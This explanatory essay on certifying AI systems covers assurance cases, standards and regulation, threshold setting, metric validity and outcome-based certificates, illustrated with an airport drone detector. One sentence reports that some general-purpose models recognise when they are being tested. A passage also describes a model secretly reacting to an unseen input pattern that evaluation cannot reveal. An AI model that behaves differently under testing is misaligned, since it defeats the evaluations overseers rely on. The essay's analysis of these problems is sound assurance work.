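Every certificate also depends on an argument, even if nobody writes it down. A buyer who accepts a pass at 2% also accepts that 2% is the right limit, that the test flights were a fair sample and that the maker has not changed the model since. An assurance case states these assumptions openly so that outsiders can challenge them. It can also combine kinds of evidence that are weak alone. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, describe attempts to raise confidence by combining consistent results from different methods, such as tests and proofs, though they doubt this is enough for systems that work in very varied surroundings.

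A structured argument can cover more than safety. In *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems*, Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir (2024) propose an assurance argument as a main part of certification for all seven of the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI, which include privacy and fairness. They tie the argument to a precise description of the conditions in which the system will operate.

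### A small case for the drone detector

A real safety case can run to hundreds of pages, but a short one for the airport has the same parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | With the detector and its alert procedure in use, drones near the runways pose an acceptable risk to aircraft |
| Context | Drones of 250 grams to 25 kilograms within a kilometre of a runway; about 50 intrusions a year, of which the regulator accepts one miss |
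| Argument | The risk is acceptable if the detector finds enough of the drones and the controllers act on its alerts in time |
| First sub-claim | The detector misses at most 2% of drones |
| Evidence | 9 misses in 1,000 independent test flights |
| Second sub-claim | Controllers halt take-offs and landings within 30 seconds of an alert |
| Evidence | Times from unannounced drills on day and night shifts |
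| Assumption | Real intruders fly at the same heights and hours as the test pilots |

A reviewer works down from the top claim, checking at each step whether the parts below are enough to support the claim. The test result is strong, since a detector at the 2% limit would rarely miss so few drones. The weak point is the assumption. Suppose a third of real intruders fly below the treetops, where the test pilots never went, and the detector misses 10% of them and 0.9% of the others. The overall miss rate is then 3.9%, or about two intruders a year instead of one, so the first sub-claim is false even though the test report is accurate.

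A defeater is an objection that, if true, would invalidate a step in the argument. The maker could answer this one by testing the model at low heights and improving it if it does badly. Or the maker could limit the claim to drones above the treetops, but the airport would then need spotters for the rest.

### AMLAS: from a hazard to a test result

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. It has six stages, and each ends with a piece of argument that the maker fills in from a template and supports with records.

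In the first stage, engineers work out what the model must do to control the hazards of the whole system. For a driverless car, the model might have to identify pedestrians in their correct position when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. The second stage turns this into measurable quantities. In the examples Hawkins and colleagues give, the box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would hold the person, and the model must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must also cope with the full range of lighting and with any pose. Experts or a simulation then check whether a model that met these requirements would make the car safe, because a model that meets the wrong requirements could otherwise pass every later stage.

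The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. The maker prepares separate data for development, internal tests and verification, and keeps the verification data from the developers. In the fourth stage, the developers train the model and record why they chose it over the alternatives.

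In the fifth stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by a test, a proof or both. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof about tiny pixel changes does little to establish how the model performs in rain. In the last stage, engineers install the model in the complete system and test it there.

AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. A case built with it explicitly assumes that the safety requirements given to the model are correct, and the wider safety case has to justify them. For the airport, AMLAS could systematically connect the 2% limit to the test flights, but it could not show that 2% is the right limit. It also focuses on models that finish learning before they enter service.

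Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS independently of the York group. They built an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator, and published its code and complete safety case. They deliberately kept the operating conditions minimal, but the safety case was still large, with the 34 kinds of records that AMLAS requires.

They also learned from the work, and could not have learned from a template, that simulated data were a particularly weak source of negative examples, meaning things that the model should not mistake for a pedestrian. The airport would have the same problem with simulated gulls. The formula that the developers used to choose between models also involved safety decisions, because it set how many false alarms to accept for one more detection. An assessor should therefore ask who chose it. The project shows that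 an outside team can complete an AMLAS case, but a simulator cannot show whether such a case predicts safety on a real road.

### UL 4600 and safety performance indicators

While AMLAS deals with one component, UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole automated vehicle. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. Its long lists of topics that a case should address help reviewers notice what the maker has left out. It requires an independent assessment but does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe any particular test.

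Its most useful idea for measurement is the safety performance indicator, which attaches a metric and a threshold to a particular claim in the case. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and everything that depends on it needs review. An ordinary performance figure isn't tied to a claim in this way, so the detector's average response time could rise by a tenth of a second without contradicting anything in the airport's case.

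Suppose that the airport flies 250 check flights each quarter, at random times and along random paths, and that the case includes the claim "the detector misses fewer than ten of each quarter's check flights". By the binomial formula, this claim would be false in only 3% of quarters if the detector's true miss rate were 2%, but in 94% of quarters if the rate had risen to 6%.

This indicator meets all four criteria that Darling and colleagues proposed. It is a number with a threshold. A breach triggers an action that the airport has chosen in advance, such as posting spotters while the certifier reopens the case. The stated chances of a false alarm and of a missed decline are a formal property, which holds if the flights are independent and the detector is equally likely to miss each one. The indicator covers development as well as operation, because the maker can run the same 250 flights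 before release to choose between two designs.

An indicator based on test flights would still not show whether the detector misses low-flying intruders if the check pilots never fly low. But indicators can also be used to check assumptions, such as the assumption that test flights go as low as intruders do. The airport could install receivers that pick up drones' radio signals and record their heights, and set a limit of 5% on the share of intruders that fly lower than any test flight. A breach would show that the assumption had failed, possibly before the detector had missed any drones. However, the receivers cannot record drones that send no signal.

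### ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles

Carmakers already had two safety standards when they began to put neural networks into cars. As Borg and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but has an inadequate design. A camera with a broken wire falls under ISO 26262, while a working pedestrian detector that overlooks somebody in a carnival costume falls under ISO 21448.

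ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both to AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. The maker derives safety requirements for the AI system, manages the data, analyses possible errors, tests the system and plans measures for once it is on the road. The maker then has to explain in an assurance argument why the results are sufficient. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no general error rate for pedestrian detectors, so the carmaker has to derive one from the vehicle's risk analysis.

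### The UN rules for driverless vehicles

Regulators have made the safety case central to the approval of driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). It adopted the same requirements under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition.

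UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* gave January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185, because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes what a manufacturer has to do. The manufacturer first defines where the vehicle will drive, including the types of road, the speed limits, the weather and the light. It runs a safety management system, which internal and independent external auditors examine periodically. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that the simulations are credible. In the safety case, it uses this evidence to argue that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The authority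 evaluates the safety case and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Once the vehicle is in use, the manufacturer has to monitor it, investigate safety-relevant events and report them.

The regime therefore combines performance tests, process audits and a structured argument, but contains very few numbers. The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, and it "shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the draft, and their absence was deliberate. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

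In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly steps in after a vehicle is on the road. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned that if the country adopted safety cases without independent review, they could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The organisation also wanted objective criteria for the comparison with a human driver, and reports of miles driven as well as crashes, since ten crashes in a month may be many or few depending on the mileage.

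Regulators have begun to look for numerical measures of safety. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission paper of October 2026 that tested possible safety performance indicators on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that in a random pair of one crash and one normal drive, the indicator ranks the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These results are promising, but the recordings come from a study of human drivers, and the score does not determine where the threshold should be.

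Other papers from the same meeting exposed gaps in the rules. Britain found requirements that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions without a matching requirement. Japan asked how to treat vehicles in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. A safety case usually divides a system into parts and argues that each is safe. This is much harder when one network performs the whole task and investigators struggle to find out why it made a mistake.

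### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can look complete and still miss a fatal hazard. In 2005, BAE Systems completed a safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft it manufactured. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, most likely because fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, and all 14 men on board died.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. He found that the people who prepared the actual safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting that belief. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Neither the Ministry of Defence, as the customer, nor QinetiQ, the independent adviser, stopped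 this.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has warned that this is a general weakness, because people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe instead. A company that wants to sell a drone detector has at least as strong an incentive to look for favorable evidence.

Haddon-Cave wanted Britain to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and prepared by people who know the aircraft. These changes would make it easier for a reviewer to find a bad assumption, but would not make the author look for one.

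### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method that requires this search. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they observe that assurance cases had worked well for traditional safety-critical systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their method keeps the familiar structure of claims, argument and evidence but makes two main changes.

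The reasoning should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true. In the airport's case, nine misses in 1,000 test flights do not by themselves imply a miss rate below 2% in use. The maker has to add side claims that the flights were independent, that they resembled real intrusions, and that the airport has installed the version the tester flew against. Each side claim needs its own support.

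The authors and reviewers also have to search systematically for defeaters and may build a whole case for the opposite conclusion. The maker can refute a defeater with evidence or change the system so that it no longer applies. Otherwise, the defeater stays in the case as a residual doubt, and whoever approves the system has to accept it openly. Under this rule, the Nimrod's open hazards would have been unresolved defeaters that someone had to accept openly before the aircraft was approved.

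Software can do part of the checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies an automated reasoning engine to cases written in this way. Such an engine can check how the claims fit together, but it cannot discover that drone pilots at this airport like to fly below the treetops. Finding such facts requires people who know the airport and gain nothing from the sale.

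### How much confidence a case deserves

Reviewers have no accepted formula for deciding whether a case is convincing enough. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score, written *x*|*y*, in which *y* is the number of defeaters in the argument and *x* is the number resolved. But a case that scores 27|30 because its maker looked thoroughly and found serious doubts may well deserve more confidence than one that scores 10|10 because its maker listed only trivial ones.

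Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation measures, which assess how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. One such measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Nine misses in 1,000 flights are about 31,000 times more likely from a detector with a miss rate of 1% than from one with a miss rate of 3%. But if 95% of good makers and 90% of poor ones can produce a tidy risk register, the register is only 1.06 times more likely to come from a good maker. This shows why a large file of documents can be weak evidence, although the percentages for most documents are guesses.

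Combining such judgments is harder still. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If any mistake would make all ten false, the chance is 95%, and if at most one could be false at a time, it is 50%. The ten judgments are compatible with any figure from 50% to 95%.

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that they can give implausible results. They also found that the methods' proponents usually offered an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves hold that no single measurement can express confidence in a case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies their method to the misuse of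 AI for cyberattacks, leaves practitioners to propose the thresholds. An assurance case therefore fails the first of the four criteria, even if some of its indicators meet that criterion.

Much then depends on the reviewers, and few experiments have measured how well they do the job. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and built a taxonomy of fallacies from the faulty reasoning they found. Their survey shows that bad arguments can get into finished safety cases, but it did not measure what share of them a typical reviewer would catch.

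A certification body could measure the share of flaws that reviewers find by planting known flaws in a case, as software engineers have long done with bugs in code. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, the detection rate is 70%. If the same reviewer also finds seven genuine flaws, the case probably contained about ten, so about three remain. This estimate assumes that genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, so it is likely to be too optimistic for a mistake like the one in the Nimrod case, where the people who should have caught the flaw shared the belief behind it.

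## Which quantities should decide, and who sets the threshold?

Even a review that found every flaw in the airport's safety case would not show whether 2% is the right limit on missed drones. Someone has to decide which quantity to limit and where to set the limit. Nessler and colleagues want testers to derive a numerical limit from the risk before the first test. Standards committees mostly write duties that apply to every sector and leave the numbers to sector authorities or the provider.

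There are good reasons for both positions. A limit chosen after the test is worth little, because a maker whose detector missed 2.8% of the drones can easily persuade itself that 3% was always the sensible limit. But a committee cannot sensibly write one limit into a standard for all computer vision, since a miss rate that is acceptable at a festival may be far too high for an airport.

### What EU law leaves open

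Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Providers must set these limits before testing, but they could still set lax ones. The Act does not explain "probabilistic". The most useful reading is a limit with a stated confidence, such as "a miss rate below 2%, with 95% confidence", but a provider could take it to mean a cut-off on the model's own probabilities.

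Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and requires providers to declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. A provider that measures a miss rate of 8% and declares 8% has met the duty to declare. The authorities decide whether 8% is appropriate, perhaps after an accident. An airport can compare two providers' declared figures only if both counted the same thing in the same conditions.

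A European standard on accuracy could settle more of this, but its drafting has barely begun. An earlier draft, prEN 18229-2, covered accuracy and robustness together. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, describes that draft as containing high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to particular domains. The committee has since split the work. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The committee has also advertised for specialists in both subjects, in StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, and called the need urgent.

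Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance but is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it is unlikely to set how many drones an airport's detector may miss. BSI, the British standards body, describes a project on biometric products that divides the work as Bisconti and Galisai recommend. The general part specifies the tests, and a profile for each application sets the parameters and passing criteria.

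For the drone detector, the closest text is prEN 18281, a draft standard on evaluating computer vision that went to enquiry in March 2026. It defines about forty metrics, with formulas and reporting rules, and states that no single metric suits every task. It also gives typical ranges of values to help readers interpret a result, but only for information. Two laboratories that follow it should calculate the same number from the same data, but someone would still have to decide which number is good enough.

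### Who may watch the drafting

The people on these committees strongly influence what providers must measure, and outsiders can see little of their work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) states that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts work for and which clients the consultants represent, and to be able to read the minutes and working documents.

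In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission recognises that it has a central role before, during and after a standard is developed, but it leaves the drafting to the standards bodies. Seven of its officials observe the AI committee but cannot vote. The Commission checks whether a finished standard matches the law and its own request, but says it has no power to interfere in the technical content if it does. It had earlier told the campaigners that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. So if a standard set a limit on misses, the Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but the limit would come from a private committee whose members the public cannot identify.

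The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission properly reviews the substance of standards. It also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures and suggested ways to do so, but the suggestions do not bind those bodies. Secrecy matters more for a threshold than for a formula, because any statistician can check a formula afterwards, while a threshold determines how much risk other people bear.

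### Deriving a limit from a tolerable failure rate

Safety engineers have a well-established way to turn an acceptable amount of harm into a numerical limit for one piece of equipment. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SIL). A function that is needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, gets a limit on its chance of failing when needed, while one that acts more often or continuously gets a limit on dangerous failures per hour.

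| Level | Chance of failure when needed (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent demands) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The engineer starts with the harm. Suppose the regulator will tolerate one collision between a drone and an aircraft at this airport every 1,000 years. Fifty drones a year stray towards the runways, and if nobody reacts, one intrusion in 1,000 ends in a collision. If *p* is the chance that the whole protection fails, the expected number of collisions per year is

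50 × 1/1,000 × p

This equals 1/1,000 when *p* is 1/50, or 2%. The airport has been applying that limit to the detector alone, but it applies to the detector and the controllers together. If the controllers react too late to 1% of alerts, the detector may miss only about 1% of the drones. To pass a test of that limit at the usual 5% significance level, the detector could miss at most 4 drones in 1,000 test flights. The detector in the airport's safety case missed 9, which was good evidence for a 2% limit but would not be enough for a 1% limit.

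The result is very sensitive to the chance of a collision, which nobody at the airport has measured. If one unnoticed intrusion in 500 ends in a collision, the allowed failure rate for the whole protection system drops to 1%. The controllers' late reactions already account for all of that 1%, so no detector would be good enough. The airport would have to train its controllers or learn more about how drones and aircraft meet, since a longer series of test flights would not help.

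The airport has 50 intrusions a year, so IEC 61508 would put its detector in the table's per-hour column, where SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years. With 50 drones a year, that is a miss rate of about 0.18%, so a 2% chance of failure when needed would not qualify, although it looks like SIL 1. The per-hour figures suit equipment that breaks and stays broken until someone repairs it, whereas a trained model may miss one drone and find the next. More fundamentally, engineers calculate these probabilities for random hardware faults. For software, the standard mainly prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level. A model's misses resemble software faults, because the same image produces the same miss every time.

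The method is still useful because it separates two decisions. The regulator should decide how many collisions are tolerable, because passengers bear the risk while the airport and the maker pay for precautions. The airport is better placed than a standards committee to convert that number into a miss rate, because it knows the runway, the radar and the control tower's routines.

### Comparing with people, or counting the cost

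Regulators who cannot agree on a tolerable rate may instead ask that the system do at least as well as a person. The UN rules for driverless vehicles use a competent and careful driver as the standard. Choosing the person and the task is difficult. In *Cleared to Land* (2019), Ryan Wallace and colleagues measured how well pilots see drones. On 40 landing approaches with a small drone near the runway, pilots spotted it 12 times. When the drone hovered, they spotted it on only 3 of 22 approaches. A detector that missed 69% of drones would beat the pilots' overall record. Trained spotters on the ground would presumably set a much higher standard.

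Human performance therefore works better as a minimum than as a target. If the detector will replace spotters, the airport should fly test drones past both and reject the detector if it does worse. If the spotters are staying, it matters more whether they and the detector miss different drones.

Economists would weigh the errors by what they cost. Suppose a false alarm stops traffic for a few minutes and costs €10,000, while a missed drone costs €500,000 on average, because one in 1,000 leads to a €500 million accident. The tower should then act on an alert if the probability *q* that it is a drone satisfies

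q × 500,000 > (1 − q) × 10,000

This is true for any *q* above about 2%. This cut-off for acting on a single alert matches the 2% limit on misses only by coincidence, because that limit applies to the detector's error rate.

Comparing costs can also lead to a different choice of detector. One that misses 1% of the 50 drones and raises 300 false alarms a year costs €3.25 million in errors. A second that misses 2% and raises 40 false alarms a year costs €0.9 million. The second has lower error costs, but a 1% limit on misses would exclude it. I don't expect many regulators to approve it, because they would be accepting more danger in exchange for fewer delays.

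The rule for acting on alerts also depends on the model's probabilities matching how often drones are present. If the detector assigns a 1% probability to images when 20% of them contain a drone, the tower will dismiss alerts that it should act on.

### Does the number measure the property?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

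Suppose the detector makes 100 predictions, 50 at 60% confidence and 50 at 80%, and 70% of each group are correct. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so the calibration error is 0. With two bins, one from 50% to 75% and one from 75% to 100%, confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points in each bin, so the error is 0.10. A certifier with a limit of 0.05 would pass the detector using one bin and fail it using two, on the same predictions.

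prEN 18281 deals with part of this by requiring anyone who uses the measure to state the number of bins. The range matters as well. If two equal bins run from 0% to 100%, both groups fall into the upper one and the error is 0 again. Using very many bins brings a different problem. In a bin of ten images where a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident, luck alone produces an average gap of about 11 points.

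A detector can be useless even if its calibration error is correctly calculated as 0. If 5% of images contain a drone, a model that always answers "no drone" with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Metrics for object detection also have a threshold. The tester counts a drone as detected if the box the detector draws around it overlaps the true box enough. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and prEN 18281 gives 0.5 as the typical minimum. If a distant drone fills 10 by 10 pixels and the detector's box is 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, the overlap is 49/151, or 0.32, which counts as a miss. The same shift on a drone of 100 by 100 pixels gives 0.89, which counts as a detection. The control tower would have received an alert in both cases, so a test with this metric could fail a detector for an error that makes no difference to the airport.

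Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach provide a systematic way to look for such problems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They borrow from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. In their terms, the property is a construct, and the metric is one attempt to measure it. A metric has construct validity if it measures the property it is meant to measure, and they divide the test for validity into several checks.

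For example, a robustness score for the detector could be the share of test images on which its output stays the same after software adds fog.

- Content validity: the score should cover the whole property, but this one ignores rain and darkness.
- Convergent validity: it should agree with other good measurements, such as flights in real fog.
- Discriminant validity: it should not capture something else. A model that always answers "no drone" scores 100%, so the score partly measures indifference to the image.
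- Predictive validity: detectors with higher scores should miss fewer drones the following winter.
- Consequential validity: using the score should not do damage. Once certificates depend on it, makers will train on artificial fog, and real fog may get less attention.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported that a widely used algorithm in American healthcare chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs well, so it would have passed an accuracy test against cost data. But cost was a poor proxy for need, because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

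Fairness poses a further difficulty because its common measures are generally incompatible, as Schweighofer and colleagues noted. Suppose a tax office uses a model to flag returns for audit and tests it on 1,000 returns from each of two regions. In the north, 500 returns contain errors, and in the south 200 do. In both regions the model flags 80% of the faulty returns, and 80% of the returns it flags are faulty. It treats the regions alike by these two measures, but it also flags 100 of the 500 correct returns in the north (20%) and only 40 of the 800 in the south (5%). Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that a model with imperfect predictions cannot equalise all three rates when faulty returns are more common in one group than in the other. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most, and people wrongly chosen for audit may disagree with the tax office.

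*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) draws on 63 publications to survey ways of scoring systems on the EU's seven principles of trustworthy AI. It found a range of established metrics for fairness, but mostly starting points for the other six principles, which include transparency, accountability and human oversight. Until better measures exist, certifiers should openly judge those six by other evidence and not invent scores for them.

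### Combining several numbers into one

Buyers like a single score, and several groups have tried to provide one. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) starts from an existing score that combines three metrics, each between 0 and 1. The score represents accuracy by how well the model ranks cases, explainability by how much its predictions change when it loses some of the input variables, and robustness by how stable its predictions are when someone disturbs the inputs. Earlier work reported the combined score without its uncertainty, which this paper adds.

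The three metrics come from the same test cases, so their errors are related. An unusually easy sample can raise all of them at once. The method accounts for this by drawing 2,000 random samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, and recalculating all three metrics on each. On a standard set of German credit data, with 700 applicants for training and 300 for testing, the correlations between the metrics were 0.29, 0.16 and 0.60 for a logistic regression model.

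If the three metrics are equally uncertain and the score is their plain average, the correct interval is wider than one that assumes independence by a factor of

R = √(1 + 2r)

where *r* is the average correlation. Here *r* is 0.35, so the interval should be about 30% wider. A score of 0.80 with a margin of 0.04 would clear a limit of 0.75. With the correct margin of 0.052, it would not.

In simulations with a known true score, Sokolov and colleagues' 95% intervals contained that score between 94.1% and 97.1% of the time, while intervals that assumed independence contained it between 80.2% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the scenario. This is convincing evidence that intervals for a composite score should be calculated jointly. The simulations don't show where the limit should be, or whether the three metrics capture the properties they stand for. For example, a model can depend heavily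 on its declared inputs even if an applicant can't understand why it refused them a loan.

Averaging also lets high scores hide a low one. A system that scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 has an average of 0.75, the same as a system that scores 0.75 on everything. The geometric mean, which is pulled down more by low values, gives the first system 0.70. Taking the lowest score gives it 0.40, which fits NIST's view that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. The choice of method therefore hides a decision about which weaknesses a buyer should tolerate.

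In *A Methodology for Auditable Trustworthiness Levels in AI Lifecycle Governance*, Ferrario (2026) uses an algorithm to learn a decision tree instead of applying a fixed formula. The tree sorts systems into levels through a series of simple tests on several measurements, such as "is the miss rate below 2%?" Auditors can read the rules, see how close a system is to the next level down, and track how its measurements drift. Ferrario demonstrates the method on synthetic histories of systems that degrade, suffer shocks or receive updates, so its performance on real systems is still unknown. The algorithm also needs examples that have already been rated, so the tree's thresholds reproduce the judgment of whoever rated them.

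### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A system could score excellently on all these measures and still fail later. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that no measure based only on a model's inputs, its outputs and the true answers in the certification data can rule out such a failure. Such measures include accuracy, calibration and the coverage of conformal prediction.

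Their proof uses two models that are identical except that one also reacts to a feature that never appears in the certification data. At the airport, this could be a pattern of coloured lights that makes the detector report "no drone". No test flight carries the lights, so both models produce the same outputs and get the same scores on every metric. The model that reacts to the lights fails once drones carrying them turn up. An evaluator can find the difference only by examining how the model works, for example by calculating how strongly its output responds to each part of the input.

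In another check, which used a feature that varies slightly in the test data, the two models' coverage differed by less than 0.005, but the measure of their inner workings differed by about 0.4. Across the experiments, predictions tended to fail first when the data drifted, while explanations tended to fail first when data were scarce or engineers had compressed the model. A monitor that doesn't need the true answers ranked later errors on climate discourse up to six years ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Letting the system abstain when the monitor raised a warning cut errors by 28%.

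The theorem shows that such a pair of models can exist but, as Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, not how common they are. Better-chosen test flights would also expose the faulty detector, if somebody thought to test the lights. Inspecting the model's internals may not reveal the fault, because the auditor needs a trustworthy picture of how a sound model behaves for comparison. Still, if a supplier offers access only through the internet and keeps the model's workings secret, an airport cannot rule out this kind of failure before it buys. Shakhovska's group suggests auditing the model at the supplier's premises or depositing it with a third party.

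### Certifying what happens in the world

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the decision on outcomes, the effects on people and institutions after deployment, rather than on outputs, such as benchmark scores and error rates in a controlled setting. For the airport, the miss rate is an output. Outcomes would include close encounters between drones and aircraft, and the hours that false alarms shut the runway. A detector with an excellent miss rate could still lead to bad outcomes if controllers stopped responding to its alarms.

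Their paper, published by the Digital Trust Council, also makes an economic argument. When good and bad systems are marketed the same way and buyers cannot tell them apart, buyers discount every claim, and careful firms get no reward for their extra spending. In a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that the paper cites, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because a firm that documents its weaknesses reveals them to competitors and lawyers, while a rival that discloses nothing avoids that exposure. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore want independent certificates based on outcomes, and in high-stakes uses they want evidence of benefit as well as of avoided harm.

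The distinction is sound, and it addresses a weakness of laboratory tests, which is that some general-purpose models can now recognise when they are being tested. But outcomes take time to observe, are few in number, and are hard to attribute. Suppose an airport had five close encounters in the year before it installed the detector and two in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed at five a year, two or fewer would still occur in 12% of years by chance. Ten airports with the same results would have 20 encounters instead of 50, which would almost never happen by chance. Even then, the detectors might not be the cause, because airports that buy them may also have hired more guards. A regulator could address this by randomising the order in which airports install detectors.

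Certificates based on outcomes come too late for the first buyers, since outcomes can be measured only once a system is in use. Waymo, for example, had no crash record until its cars were on the road. It makes sense to issue a provisional certificate based on test performance, then grant a full one if the outcomes are good enough.

### What would settle the dispute

Incident data could show who is right about thresholds. An aviation authority could set a threshold for drone detectors at airports, publish each detector's certification test result, and record how many drones each one missed in service. The count of missed drones would have to come from an independent source, such as radar or radio receivers, because a detector cannot log drones it does not detect.

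Suppose 60 airports have 50 drone intrusions a year each. Half use detectors that missed about 1% of drones in the test, and half use detectors that missed about 3%. If the test predicts performance in service, the two groups should miss about 15 and 45 drones in the first year, a difference too large to be chance. If both miss about 30, the test measures the wrong thing, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

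A second comparison would test the limit by checking whether close encounters are more common at airports whose detectors fall short of it. If they clearly are, Nessler and colleagues have a strong case for putting the limit in the rules. If the encounters depend mainly on local factors such as traffic, radar cover and controllers' reaction times, each airport needs its own limit, and the committees are right to leave the number out of the standard.

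## Must a measurement trigger a response?

An airport gains nothing from a good metric and a sensible limit if nobody acts when the detector exceeds that limit. Darling and colleagues therefore include a link to action among their four criteria. The fourth level of their robustness scale requires monitoring with triggers, and the fifth requires formally verified mechanisms that guarantee the response.

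Measurements can also be useful purely as evidence. IABG, a German company that sells AI assurance, turns its results into auditable evidence to support release decisions. Automatic responses can themselves cause harm. If high uncertainty triggers a runway closure when there is no drone, aircraft have to circle or divert, and controllers trust the next warning a little less.

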